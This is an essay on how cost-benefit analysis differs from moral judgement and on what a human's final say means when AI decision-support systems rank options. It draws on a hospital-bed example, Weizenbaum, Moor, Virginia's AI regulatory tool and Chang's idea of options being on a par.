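# Cost-benefit reasoning, moral judgement and the human's final say in AI-supported decisions

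## The question and the parts of a decision

A decision-support system gives forecasts, rankings or recommendations to a person who has the authority to decide. Doctors, officials, judges and military commanders now work with such systems, many of which use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict the effects of each option. To recommend an option, a system also needs a way to compare them. A common method is cost-benefit reasoning, which adds up the expected good and bad effects of each option and compares the totals.

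Moral judgement seems wider than cost-benefit reasoning. It means deciding what ought to be done in a case by considering all the moral reasons, including rights, duties and fairness as well as good and bad effects. Some philosophers think a careful enough sum of effects already covers all of these, while others think it misses the part that matters most. Computers have made this old disagreement a practical one, because if a machine can do the sum, and perhaps more, it is no longer obvious what remains for the person who approves the result.

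Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A computer system uses their records to predict how each would do with and without the bed, then ranks one above the other. The doctor on duty looks at the ranking and gives the order. Much of what shaped that order happened before the doctor saw the ranking, though most people would say the doctor decided, and the hospital's paperwork would record it that way.

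### Five tasks

A decision like this one involves five tasks:

1. Listing the options. The hospital can give the bed to one patient or to the other. It might also move a recovering patient out of intensive care early, send one of the two to another hospital, or draw lots. An option that never makes the list has no chance, however good it is.
2. Forecasting the effects of each option: who would probably survive, for how long and in what state of health.
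3. Weighing those effects against each other. A forecast may show that the bed would bring one patient more years of life and the other more relief from pain. It cannot show which of these counts for more.
4. Authorising one option. A ranking on a screen moves nobody into a bed. Somebody whose word the staff will act on has to give the order.
5. Answering for the decision afterwards. That means giving reasons to the family of the patient who went without, facing a review or a lawsuit, and repairing what anyone can still repair.

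An experienced doctor may do the first four tasks in a minute without noticing that they are separate. The distinction matters once a machine is involved, because it can take over some of the tasks and leave the rest to the doctor.

A decision-support system can take over some or all of the listing, forecasting and weighing while the doctor still formally decides. It cannot take over authorising, because a system that admitted patients on its own would no longer be supporting anybody's decision. Answering for the decision also stays with people, but for a different reason. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) held that a computer that is not a person can cause an outcome without bearing legal or moral responsibility for it, and remarked that nobody can sue a computer.

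Moor's paper also describes MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, often before the laboratory had positively identified the bacteria. The physician entered test results and other facts about the patient. MYCIN then named the likely organisms, prompted the physician for a few more details (allergies, kidney and liver function, the site of the infection) and recommended a treatment. It used more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action, and could display how it had reached its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75% of cases. The program did almost all the work leading up to the prescription, using rules based on human experts' criteria, but the physician still did the prescribing.

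The physician kept the final say there, as the doctor does in the case of the single bed. The final say is the authority to accept, change or reject a system's recommendation before it takes effect. A right to complain to the hospital's board the next morning is worth having, but it is not a final say, because by then a patient is already in the bed. Authority comes from rules, but a rule that lets the doctor reject the ranking does not give the doctor the time to check it or the courage to go against it.

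So people with the same final say can do very different amounts of the deciding. One doctor might examine both patients and form a view before looking at the ranking. Another might start from the ranking and look for something wrong with it. A third, with other emergencies waiting, might glance at the top name and click "accept". The hospital's records would look identical in all three cases, even though the first doctor did the weighing and the third did none of it. We therefore learn little from knowing that "a human made the decision" unless we also know which of the tasks the human did.

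### Where the question came from

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw this problem early and wrote about it angrily. In the 1960s he had built ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist. He chose a style of therapy in which the therapist mostly draws the patient out, so that the patient would supply the knowledge of the world that the program lacked. According to Ian Angus's *Wisdom and Machines* (1979), admirers still hailed ELIZA as the groundwork for cheap electronic psychotherapy. Weizenbaum was astounded, and spent years working out why people were so ready to hand psychotherapy to a machine.

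Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, wrote about the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games that the Pentagon ran on computers. Teams of programmers had patched such systems together over many years, and most of the original programmers had left before anyone used them. He contrasted them with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics. A user who thinks Mathlab has produced a wrong answer is, programming errors aside, disputing a particular mathematical theory, which the user can examine. The military systems rested on no theory that anyone could examine. Policy makers who relied on them kept only "the illusion" that they were setting the questions and answering them, and no human being was responsible any longer for the results.

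Of the five tasks, the officials still did the authorising, but the listing, forecasting and weighing were done elsewhere, and nobody answered for the decisions. Weizenbaum thought the loss of the listing was especially serious. "Whoever dictates the questions in large part determines the answers," he wrote. He gave no figures for how often officials overruled their machines, so the article shows how a final say could become a formality, but not how often it did.

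Four years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum made the worry more general by distinguishing deciding from choosing. According to the American Social Science Research Council's entry on the book (SSRC's *Computer Power and Human Reason*), deciding is computation, which a programmer can ultimately write down as a procedure. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in emotions and other non-numerical factors, and can compare apples with oranges without first quantifying them. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, also connects the distinction to the political thinker Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quoted on policymakers who prided themselves on being rational and who "did not judge; they calculated".

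The example of apples and oranges supports Weizenbaum less than it seems to. Angus pointed out that anyone can add them by counting both as pieces of fruit. But the arithmetic cannot establish whether "pieces of fruit" was the right description to count under. Similarly, the hospital can compare its two patients on one scale once it describes them both as people who stand to gain some amount of healthy life, but the resulting sum does not show whether that description leaves out something important. Weizenbaum's point is better put as a claim that choosing what to count requires judgement before any calculation than as a claim that some things cannot be expressed in numbers. Angus also fairly complained that the book explains at length what is wrong with calculation but says little about what judgement is.

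*Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012) reverses Weizenbaum's use of "choose" and "decide", so that software agents choose without deciding. On this account, picking an action from a menu is mere choice, which machines make all the time. To take a decision, an agent must also act in a role that gives its decisions weight for others, and it is hard to imagine a machine in such a role unless it stands in for a person. An earlier paper, *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011), likewise defines a decision as the act of an agent who is responsible for it, and treats the preparatory work as an input, not part of the decision. By that definition, the doctor who clicks "accept" without reading has fully decided, though Weizenbaum would have called it an illusion.

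Weizenbaum reserved a mental capacity for human beings, but a machine might one day acquire such a capacity, or turn out to have it already. The two later papers instead tie deciding to a social position that carries authority and responsibility. People can grant or refuse a machine that position whatever its capacities are.

Moor had made much the same distinction in 1979, and more clearly. He began with the objection that computers do not really make decisions. In a narrow sense, he wrote, making a decision is just selecting a course of action, as when someone picks any card during a card trick. In a broad sense, it also includes investigating the possible courses, evaluating them, and selecting on that basis. A sceptic might allow that computers decide in the narrow sense, as a tossed coin does, but deny that they ever decide in the broad sense.

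Moor's answer was a checkers (draughts) program written by the computer scientist Arthur Samuel. It looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a formula that weighted features of the board. It adjusted those weights over many games, some against itself, until it could beat a champion. Moor argued that nobody would hesitate to call this decision making if a human player did it. He added that the program did not need to be conscious of what it did, since people pick their clothes and steer through heavy traffic with little awareness of deciding anything.

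The argument works for checkers, where the rules define winning and Samuel's program only had to learn which features of the board lead to it. When two people need one bed, there are no such rules to say what a good outcome is. Moor recognised this difference. He thought computers might one day justifiably make a very wide range of decisions, but that they should never decide what people's basic goals and values are, or which of them come first.

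A last objection was that people make the decisions and merely use computers to do it. Moor replied that this confuses the power to make decisions with the ability to make them. Power comes from being in the right situation and having the authority. Many people may be able to make the decisions of a president of the United States, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from being elected. The hospital's system may have the ability to work out who should get the bed while the doctor has all the power. A tired doctor may also have the power to overrule a ranking without the ability to tell whether it is wrong. Moor also had a practical reason for wanting people to call computers decision makers. He feared that any other way of speaking would hide how much control people were handing over.

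### What remains to be settled

Three questions come out of this history.

Is moral judgement different from cost-benefit reasoning? If not, a system that forecasts and weighs more accurately than the doctor is the better judge of who should get the bed, and only its accuracy is left to argue about. If it is different, someone has to explain how, and Angus found no such explanation in Weizenbaum's book.

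We cannot tell from the ranking alone whether a system can exercise moral judgement, because it might put the two patients in the same order as a wise doctor would without taking account of any of the doctor's reasons. Weizenbaum thought that computers ought not to judge even where they could get the answer right, and Moor replied that their competence was an empirical question.

If a system can exercise judgement, should a person still have the final say? Moor's distinction shows why this question should be kept separate from the question about ability, though people tend to confuse the two. A president's authority does not come from being the best decision maker in the country, and a doctor's authority over the bed might also rest on something other than being better at the job than the machine.

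*Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) outlines what a meaningful final say requires. Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist who worked on MYCIN, was highly critical of Weizenbaum's book but drew a test of competence from it. Competent managers understand the basis for a program's decisions and remain able and willing to override it. A doctor who clicks "accept" without reading the recommendation fails this test, despite having the authority to decide. The program should help users meet it by displaying its line of reasoning and letting them query its assumptions.

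Moor doubted that people should always keep even the authority. He imagined a world in which computers drive cars far more safely than people do, and accidents rise sharply whenever people override the computers. He thought the moral argument in that case favours taking the override away.

The argument has continued since. Cox (2026), in a law review article, calls the two camps "machinists" and "humanists". Humanists often argue that a human decision-maker can explain a decision, while machinists argue that a machine will make a better one. Cox offers each camp a new reason to doubt the other's argument.

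## How an automated cost-benefit analysis reaches its answer

Anyone who claims that a machine decides better than a person needs a way to score decisions. The best-developed way is cost-benefit analysis (CBA), the formal version of cost-benefit reasoning, which usually expresses all effects in money. Governments had economists do this long before anyone automated it. Shrader and Mechanick (2026), in *Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, trace the American requirement to 1981, when the president ordered agencies to weigh the benefits and costs of their most important regulations. A program that takes over the work still has to complete each step of the analysis, even if it has to guess.

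### The steps and the formula

The analyst starts by listing the options and deciding whose gains and losses count. For the single hospital bed, that might be only the two patients, or it might also include their families or anyone who needs the bed next week while it is still occupied. The analyst then lists the effects on each person, such as years of life, pain and expense, and estimates how likely each effect is.

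At this point the effects are still in different units. A value weight, the number that fixes how much one kind of effect counts against another, converts them into a single unit. Discounting then shrinks the effects that arrive later. Finally the analyst adds everything up and recommends the option with the highest total, called its expected net benefit:

ENB(a) = Σₛ p(s | a) × Σᵢ Σₖ Σₜ [ vₖ × xᵢₖₜ(a, s) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ ]

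- ENB(a) is the expected net benefit of option a, and Σ means "add up over all of these".
- s is a possible outcome, such as "the first patient lives and the second dies". p(s | a) is its probability if the hospital chooses option a.
- i is a person, k is a kind of effect, and t is the number of years from now.
- xᵢₖₜ(a, s) is the amount of effect k that person i gets in year t. Benefits are positive and costs are negative.
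- vₖ is the value weight for that kind of effect.
- r is the yearly discount rate. At 3%, an effect ten years away counts for about 74% of the same effect today.

The probabilities and amounts are forecasts. They can also contain hidden value choices, but a long run of cases will show how accurate they were. Somebody has to choose the discount rate r and every v, because no number of cases will show that, for example, 3% was the right rate.

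American regulators have used labour-market data to set the value of preventing a death. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained the method in *Your Money or Your Life*, a book review in The New Republic from about 2004. Studies had found that workers who faced a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 of dying in an accident earned on average about $61 a year more. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million per death, the figure the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was then using. Nobody may buy a life for that sum, which the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2010) describes in *Cost–Benefit Analysis* as what society tends to pay, or ought to pay, to save one.

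The discount rate can matter even more than the value of a life. Federal analysts at the time discounted money at about 7% a year and applied the same rate to health, so preventing 1,000 cancers twenty years later counted the same as preventing 260 immediately. Sunstein, who otherwise defended CBA, thought regulators had not reflected enough on this, since people, unlike money, do not earn interest. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in *Benefit-Cost Analysis As A Source Of Information About Welfare* (1990) that discounting future prices may be necessary to measure future costs accurately, but discounting future welfare can systematically mismeasure it.

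### One bed, four rankings

Suppose the bed would raise patient A's chance of survival from 20% to 60%, and A would live another 30 years if saved. It would raise patient B's chance from 10% to 80%, and B would live another 15 years if saved. A therefore gains 0.4 × 30 = 12 expected years of life and B gains 0.7 × 15 = 10.5, so the system ranks A first.

The full formula adds up both patients' expected years under each option. If A gets the bed, A can expect 18 years and B 1.5, for a total of 19.5. If B gets it, A can expect 6 years and B 12, for a total of 18. The difference is again 1.5 years in favour of A.

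The hospital could count lives saved instead of years. It could weight each of A's years at 0.8 because A has a lifelong disability. Or it could ignore the disability and discount future years at 3%.

| What the system counts | A gains | B gains | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected years of life | 12 | 10.5 | A |
| Expected lives saved | 0.4 | 0.7 | B |
| Expected years, A's weighted at 0.8 | 9.6 | 10.5 | B |
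| Expected years, discounted at 3% a year | 7.8 | 8.4 | B |

Each patient's chance of survival and expected years of life are the same in every row, and A has the disability in all of them. Discounting favours B because it reduces the value of distant years the most, and half of A's 30 years come after B's 15 would have ended.

Small changes can reverse the order. B ranks first if A's years are given a weight below 0.875, or if the discount rate is above about 1.9%. A programmer who set the rate at 2% instead of 1.5% would give the bed to B instead of A, and the doctor could not tell from the ranking that the choice of rate had decided this.

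The third row is an analysis in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A QALY is one year of life multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1 for the quality of health during that year. Health economists often compare the number of QALYs a treatment adds with its cost. CBA in money also gives health a monetary value. This lets a government compare an intensive-care bed with a safer road junction, or conclude that neither is worth its cost.

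The two methods can rank the patients differently. If each death prevented is valued at a flat $6.1 million, giving the bed to A is worth about $2.4 million and giving it to B about $4.3 million, so B comes first. This method ignores A's longer life expectancy. If the analysis instead counts years of life, without weighting them for disability, A comes first.

The methods also favour different people. Many money values are based on what people are willing to pay, and Hansson points out that this gives the rich more influence unless the analyst corrects for income. QALYs give rich and poor equal weight, but they give a year of a disabled person's life less weight than a year of a non-disabled person's life, and many people would object to that as strongly as they would to favouring the rich.

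### Virginia's tool

Cost-benefit analysis used to take so long that governments reserved it for important decisions. Less than 2% of US federal regulations count as economically significant and so require a detailed analysis. But under Governor Glenn Youngkin, who took office in 2022, Virginia required its agencies to do a cost-benefit analysis of every new regulation, usually in no more than ten pages, according to the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management's *End of Administration Report* (2026). Old regulations mostly went without one until 2025, when the office started using AI.

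Reeve Bull, who directed the office and is recommending its approach to the federal government, describes how the tool worked in *AI-Empowered Regulatory Reform*. It produced a very preliminary cost-benefit analysis of a regulation in about 20 seconds. A more thorough one took 15 to 20 minutes, during which the tool searched the web for studies to cite. It relied on public sources as far as possible. Where it found none, it made an educated guess and disclosed this. Bull found that it disclosed its guesses reliably as long as its instructions explicitly asked it to.

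The tool used these analyses to draw up a "heat map" of regulations with high costs or low benefits. It also compared Virginia's rules with those of other states and separated requirements set by statute from those an agency could drop. Officials then chose which regulations to examine more closely. Bull told the public broadcaster WHRO (2025) that the tool was "another set of eyes" and that agencies would get the reports and decide on cuts themselves.

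Bull reports the tool's speed but doesn't compare its estimates with those of an economist working on the same regulations. The tool's disclosure of its guesses is a merit, and many human analysts could learn from it. But a guess can turn a regulation red on the heat map just as a well-sourced estimate can, and an official working from the map may not check which it was. The programme's headline figures don't settle how accurate the estimates are either. The office says that four years of reform saved Virginians $1.4 billion a year, but agencies had already reached their original target of cutting a quarter of requirements before the AI pilot began.

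The tool was cheap. WHRO reported a three-month contract worth $150,000 with the firm Vulcan, and the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) put the office's total spending on AI software and consultants at $250,000. The new governor, Abigail Spanberger, did not continue the office, and on 30 June 2026 she signed *Executive Order 17 (2026) Development and Review of State Agency Regulations*, which rescinded the order behind the pilot and all guidance about it. The Department of Planning and Budget now has 45 days to prepare the economic analysis for an ordinary proposed regulation.

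### Federal plans to draft rules

The federal plans use language models differently, to draft the rule and the reasons for it. Normally, an agency that expects a rule to have an economic effect of $100 million or more must write a regulatory impact analysis, which compares the costs and benefits of several alternatives. It sends the rule and the analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the president's budget office. Other agencies review the package, and members of the public comment on it. The agency then revises its work before a second review.

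In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. People who attended a demonstration for more than 100 staff recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in keywords on a topic from the audience and got back something that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking. One staff member noticed that the text of the actual regulation seemed to be missing.

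The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to notes of the meeting, he said the rules didn't even need to be very good: "We want good enough." ProPublica's account is about drafting rules, not estimating their costs and benefits. For a major rule, though, a 30-day timetable would leave very little time for the impact analysis, which often runs to hundreds of pages.

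Gemini's guesses would also be harder to find than those of Virginia's tool, which had instructions to flag them. A language model can write false statements as fluently as true ones. The presenter expected staff to catch such errors, and one employee understood him to mean that their jobs would be "to proofread this machine product".

Other agencies have related projects. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) mentions a Treasury tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents to rescind them. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting unit, proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, with AI drafting the paperwork and attorneys editing it. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that private contractors develop many of the government's AI systems under procurement rules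 that favour quick purchases, often without a thorough transparency audit. An agency might then be unable to say who chose a value weight, or why.

Legally, the agency still signs off on the analysis. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, argues that it may not just rubber-stamp or proofread what a model has written, though this argument is untested in court. Ascher's essay on first principles adds that an agency should not use a model's output if checking it would take as much work as doing the analysis from scratch. An official can easily read a study that the tool cites, but would have to redo the whole search to find out whether the tool has missed a large benefit.

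Outsiders may not know that there is an AI analysis to check. The law professor Bridget Dooling notes that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules, and that AI-generated text can pass undetected (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel worries that if agencies' incentives stay the same, AI may give them better-looking justifications without improving their decisions. CBA is especially open to this abuse because an agency that can run an analysis in 20 seconds can run it fifty times with different weights and publish the version it likes.

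### Problems inside the analysis

Some difficulties are inherent to cost-benefit analysis, so better software would not remove them. The most discussed is whether values such as life and money can be measured on the same scale at all, but other difficulties would remain even if they could.

One choice is what to analyse. Bull lists four uses of AI in Virginia's pilot: finding regulations with high costs and low benefits, comparing them with other states' regulations, consolidating overlaps, and shortening text. All four are meant to find something to cut, not a missing regulation that would do more good than harm. The pilot could therefore be accurate about every rule it examined and still push the state towards less regulation. Weizenbaum's warning about whoever dictates the questions applies here.

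Cost-benefit analysis can also support new regulations. Sunstein describes "prompt letters", in which the president's budget office asks agencies to issue regulations whose benefits seem to exceed their costs. A 2002 letter helped bring about a rule that made food companies disclose trans fats. The government expected the rule to save hundreds of lives a year.

Deciding which options to include raises a similar difficulty. Hansson gives the example of an analysis that finds the best possible road system but misses that trains would have been better. In the hospital case, suppose that another hospital nearby has a free bed, and that B would have a 50% chance of surviving if transferred there by ambulance. Giving A the local bed and transferring B would bring 25.5 expected years in total, against 19.5 for the better of the original two options. It would also win under the other three ways of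 counting. If the system never lists the transfer, people will argue over weights and discount rates without considering the best of the three options.

Widening the boundary of the analysis also creates problems. Hansson argues that an analysis that tried to cover everything at once would run into the same troubles as central planning.

CBA also tends to omit effects that are hard to predict or to express in numbers. Hansson mentions social isolation and growing tension between social classes. This biases the analysis whenever one option has mostly countable drawbacks and the other has mostly uncountable ones. Virginia's office, for instance, reports that cutting the mandatory training of cosmetologists from 1,500 hours to 1,000 saves about $2.7 million a year. Training hours are easy to count, but the report gives no figure for what customers might lose if cosmetologists know less. They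 may lose nothing, but the saving alone cannot show that.

Some effects are easy to measure but perhaps should be left out of the analysis. If patient A earns more than patient B, saving A will probably bring in more tax, and a system could add that to the total. Most people would not want a hospital to choose its patients by salary. The formula works with any effect that somebody enters, so a person has to decide to leave this one out.

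Hansson reports two replies from defenders of cost-benefit analysis. The first is that analysts can include everything, even a price for inequality. They could, but they invoke such analyses far more often than they carry them out. The second is that the analysis covers only part of a decision, and that people should discuss the rest separately. This reply describes more accurately what analysts do, but anyone who accepts it gives up the idea that the option with the highest total should automatically win.

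An analysis can also go wrong by borrowing values from a different setting. When the EPA analysed a new limit on arsenic in drinking water, it used values of life from studies of male workers' pay for dangerous jobs. Hansson notes that it could have looked at what people pay for bottled water instead. Using the workplace figure assumes that a death from tap water matters as much as a death at work, although some risks are much easier to avoid than others. Automation makes such borrowing more likely, because a tool that searches the web for a number will find numbers that people produced for other purposes.

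The deepest problem is that the formula sums over all persons i, so a large enough gain to one person offsets a loss to another. Hansson separates the claim that we can compare A's gain with B's loss and say which is bigger from the claim that the bigger one cancels the smaller. We can accept the first and reject the second, because B's family has lost just as much however well A does.

Economists often justify adding up gains and losses with a test called a potential Pareto improvement. A change passes if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off. Railton explains that nobody has to pay this compensation. In the bed example nobody could, because A cannot give years of life to B. Railton also considers the argument that gains and losses even out over many decisions, so everyone can expect to benefit eventually. He replies that we cannot assume the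 gains and losses will fall at random. People in poor health who live near a busy road, for example, may lose out in one decision after another.

The obvious alternative, requiring that no individual ends up worse off, does not help much here. Compared with leaving the bed empty, giving it to A harms nobody and neither does giving it to B, so both options pass and the test gives no reason to prefer one. In public policy the test is too strict. Railton imagines a railway whose dust drifts onto private land. If every owner has to consent, a single owner can block the line or hold out for an enormous payment.

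A milder correction still adds up gains and losses but gives extra weight to those of some people. A 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guidance on CBA, let agencies give more weight to a dollar that goes to someone with a low income, because an extra dollar benefits a poorer person more. Many academic economists supported the change, while defenders of traditional CBA opposed it. In 2025 the government went back to the 2003 version. Such weights would change how large a gain to one person must be to outweigh a loss to another, but would still assume that some gain is always large enough.

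### The case for the analysis as information

Sunstein was reviewing *Priceless*, in which Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued that government should abandon cost-benefit analysis and take precautions against serious threats instead. He agreed that a flat $6.1 million per life was crude and that it mattered whether the risks fell on the poor, but he thought these were reasons to improve the analysis.

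His main argument was that nobody can avoid putting a value on risk. In his example, the strictest limit on arsenic in drinking water would cost $900 million a year and prevent at most five deaths. A government that adopted it would be spending at least $180 million per death prevented, about thirty times the EPA's figure, even if nobody did the calculation. If the same money could save more people elsewhere, the public ought to know. A call for precaution does not settle whether the limit should be ten parts per billion or three.

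The argument works well against people who think that refusing to calculate frees them of moral responsibility. It is weaker as a defence of the number itself, because we can work out an implied price for almost any decision after the fact, including decisions that people made for other reasons.

Sunstein also showed that a careful count can include people who are otherwise neglected. Strict testing of new medicines prevents deaths from dangerous drugs, but it also causes deaths among patients waiting for a good one. These deaths are easy to overlook because no drug caused them. Cost-benefit studies also strongly supported removing lead from petrol, so the method does not always favour industry.

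The table of four rankings might work similarly for the doctor with one bed. A doctor who feels that B should obviously have the bed can look for the row that supports that feeling. It may be the number of lives saved, or it may be A's disability, in which case the doctor might want to reconsider.

Railton defends a more limited role for CBA, and his defence withstands more of the objections. He treats the analysis as information about how a policy would affect people's welfare, not as the decision itself. People who disagree about justice can all use this information, but they need more than the total. Railton wants analysts to report who receives which benefits and who bears which costs, and to give ranges instead of single figures. If A's chance of survival with the bed could be between 50% and 70%, A's gain lies between 9 and 15 years. B's gain of 10.5 years falls inside that range, so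 a screen that shows only "A first" hides how close the two are.

On this view, how the system presents its results matters a good deal. The same model and forecasts could produce a table of gains and losses under several value weightings, which would inform the doctor's decision, or a single ranked list, which would mostly serve as an instruction.

Railton goes further and rejects CBA even as a test that a policy must pass before anyone asks whether it is fair. Compensation for a past injustice may cost the payers more than it benefits the recipients. A government that insisted on a positive total would then rule out the payment before considering whether it owed the money.

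## What moral judgement considers that a sum can leave out

If the doctor follows Railton's advice and treats the analysis as information, they have a table of gains and losses but still have to decide what to do. People usually call this "using your judgement", which doesn't explain much.

### What moral judgement is

Philosophers use the phrase "moral judgement" in several ways. In *Moral judgement*, Cullity (2011) distinguishes the activity of thinking about whether something is right or fair, the state of mind this produces, what the person then believes, and a capacity "to go beyond the application of rules". The phrase can also be used to praise someone who uses that capacity well. The doctor with one bed needs to exercise moral judgement in the first sense, by deciding what ought to be done in the light of all the moral reasons.

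This definition does not specify what the moral reasons are. Hooker's *Moral Theory & its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action* describes act-consequentialists as thinking that an act is right if it produces at least as much total value as any alternative. On their view, a perfect judge and a perfect calculator would always agree, so the definition alone can't show that a sum leaves anything out. It does rule out three things that people often mistake for judgement.

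One such consideration is intuition. A doctor may look at the two patients and feel at once that B should have the bed. This feeling becomes a judgement only if the doctor asks what supports it and would drop it if nothing did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes reasoning as thinking that a person guides responsibly, by assessing reasons, towards a well-supported answer. People often fall short of this. Many can't give a reason for a moral intuition when asked to defend it, and the order in which researchers present imaginary cases can change even professional philosophers' answers.

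Following rules is not enough either, because rules can conflict. If the hospital has one rule favouring whoever arrived first and another favouring whoever would benefit most, they conflict when A arrived first and B would benefit more. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that the duty to keep a promise gives way to the duty to prevent a serious accident, but he saw no general rules for how strict duties are compared with one another. People often turn to similar cases instead, such as when they ask whether a surrogate-motherhood contract is more like hiring a babysitter or paying for sex. No rule determines which comparison is better, though people can give reasons for either.

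A preference is also different from a moral judgement. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who could stay with his mother, who had nobody else, or leave to join the Free French forces. Sartre chose the example to make it seem absurd for the student to decide by finding out which he wanted more. A doctor might prefer to save patient A because A is better company, but that is no evidence that A has a stronger claim to the bed. Similarly, a cost-benefit analysis based on willingness to pay can accurately measure what people want without settling what they ought to do.

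### When A already has the bed

Wolff, in *Making the World Safe for Utilitarianism*, calls the pure form of cost-benefit analysis a "consequentialism of money". He thinks it faces the standard objection to utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that maximises total well-being. The objection is that the theory ignores what John Rawls called "the separateness of persons". Robert Nozick agreed, writing that sacrificing one person for others "uses him and benefits the others". The objection would explain Hansson's point that a bigger gain to one patient need not cancel another's loss, since the gain and the loss fall on different people.

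That doesn't help much to decide who gets an empty bed, since someone will go without one no matter what the doctor does. It better supports a narrower idea, the moral constraint, which is a rule against treating someone in a certain way even when doing so would produce more good overall.

Suppose the hospital ranks patients by expected lives saved, so B comes first. But A arrived an hour ago and is already in the bed. If the staff move A out, A's chance of survival drops to what it would have been without intensive care, and B's chance with the bed is the same as before. Every number in the formula is unchanged, so the expected number of lives saved is still higher if B gets the bed. But the staff would now have to disconnect A from a ventilator for B's sake. Many people who would have given B the empty bed would refuse to do that.

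Ethicists disagree about whether they would be right. Some hold that withdrawing care is morally no different from withholding it, because the patient ends up in the same position and because doctors would hesitate to try treatments that might not work if stopping were worse than never starting. Others reply that the hospital has taken on A's care and A's family now relies on it, so removing A is closer to doing harm than to failing to help. The first view is most convincing when a treatment has stopped helping the patient, but A's treatment is still helping, and A would lose it only because B stands to gain more.

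Behind this dispute is an older one about killing and letting die. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a greedy man who finds his young cousin unconscious in the bath. In one version he turns on the tap and the boy drowns. In the other the water is already running, and he lets the boy drown. The two seem equally bad, so Rachels concluded that the distinction doesn't matter morally. Shelly Kagan called the error in this kind of argument the "additive fallacy". A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may make a large difference in another. The greedy man wants the boy dead in both versions, and that may be bad enough to hide any difference between killing and letting die. The doctor doesn't want either patient dead, so the distinction may still matter in that case.

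Studies of the brain haven't settled the matter. People with damage to the prefrontal lobes tend to use more straightforwardly consequentialist reasoning than other people. Some researchers think this suggests that competent moral reasoning includes constraints, while Joshua Greene and others think the emotional responses of the healthy brain interfere with sounder reasoning about consequences.

A better way to defend the sum is to compare rules instead of single decisions. Someone might have an even chance of turning out to be A or B. Their chance of surviving is 35% if the first arrival always keeps the bed, and 50% if the bed goes to whoever gains the larger chance of survival, even when that means moving someone out. Anyone in that position would have good reason to want the second rule. Wolff likewise suggests that public policies which allow uncompensated losses may in time benefit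 even the worst off, though Railton's doubt about where the losses fall applies here too.

The argument works well for a hospital that is writing its admission rules and will tell patients about them, but it is a weaker reason to move A tonight if the hospital admitted A without such a rule. Wolff defends cost-benefit analysis only as a procedure for making decisions, and only under conditions he thinks may rarely, if ever, be met.

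### Two patients and no common scale

In the case of the empty bed, one argument for giving it to A is that A would gain more years of life, while one for giving it to B is that B needs it more, with only a 10% chance of surviving without it. Years of life and need may be incommensurable values, meaning they cannot be measured on one common scale.

The lack of a common unit wouldn't by itself make a choice difficult. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) points out that no unit measures what a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each add to someone's well-being, but the achievement clearly adds more. She still thinks that if such incommensurability were widespread, cost-benefit analysis and QALY-based rationing would be inaccurate at best, because both depend on a common unit.

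Chang's main argument concerns choices where neither option seems better. Suppose a diner finds that lemon sorbet tastes neither better nor worse than apple pie. To test whether the two taste equally good, we can add enough whipped cream to the pie that the diner definitely likes it more than before. If the plain pie had been exactly as good as the sorbet, the improved pie would now be better than the sorbet. But the diner may still find neither one tastier, in which case the original two were not equally good. Chang uses desserts because diners are the authority on what tastes good to them, so the result is hard to explain by ignorance.

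The same test applies to the choice between the patients. Suppose the doctor thinks neither has the better claim, then learns that A would live another 30 years and six months if saved, not 30. If the claims had been exactly equal, the extra six months should decide the choice in A's favour, but few doctors would think they did.

Chang concludes that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal, and she calls such options "on a par". She thinks people overlook this possibility because they assume values behave like weights, where one thing has to be heavier than another, lighter, or the same. But values also have qualities. The sorbet and the pie are pleasant in quite different ways, and that difference doesn't make either one better.

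| How two options compare | Difference in value | What the chooser can do |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | Favours one of them | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | Zero | Pick either, for instance with a coin |
| On a par | Real, but favours neither | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| Incomparable | None | Plump for one, without guidance from reason |

If the options are on a par, more information won't settle the choice, and tossing a coin would wrongly treat them as equal. Chang argues that a person can create a new reason by committing to something. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to financial security, and the security of a legal career then gives her a new reason to choose law. Without this power, Chang argues, rational people could only discover and obey reasons, and would have no part in deciding what they have most reason to do.

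Kozlovski (2023) says in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* that people need to make such commitments, and that they would give up the power to shape who they are if they handed hard choices to an AI system. Chang is less strict. She allows that it is also rational to drift into law because it is safe or pleases one's parents, since drifting goes against none of the reasons, though the drifter misses the chance to decide what to stand for.

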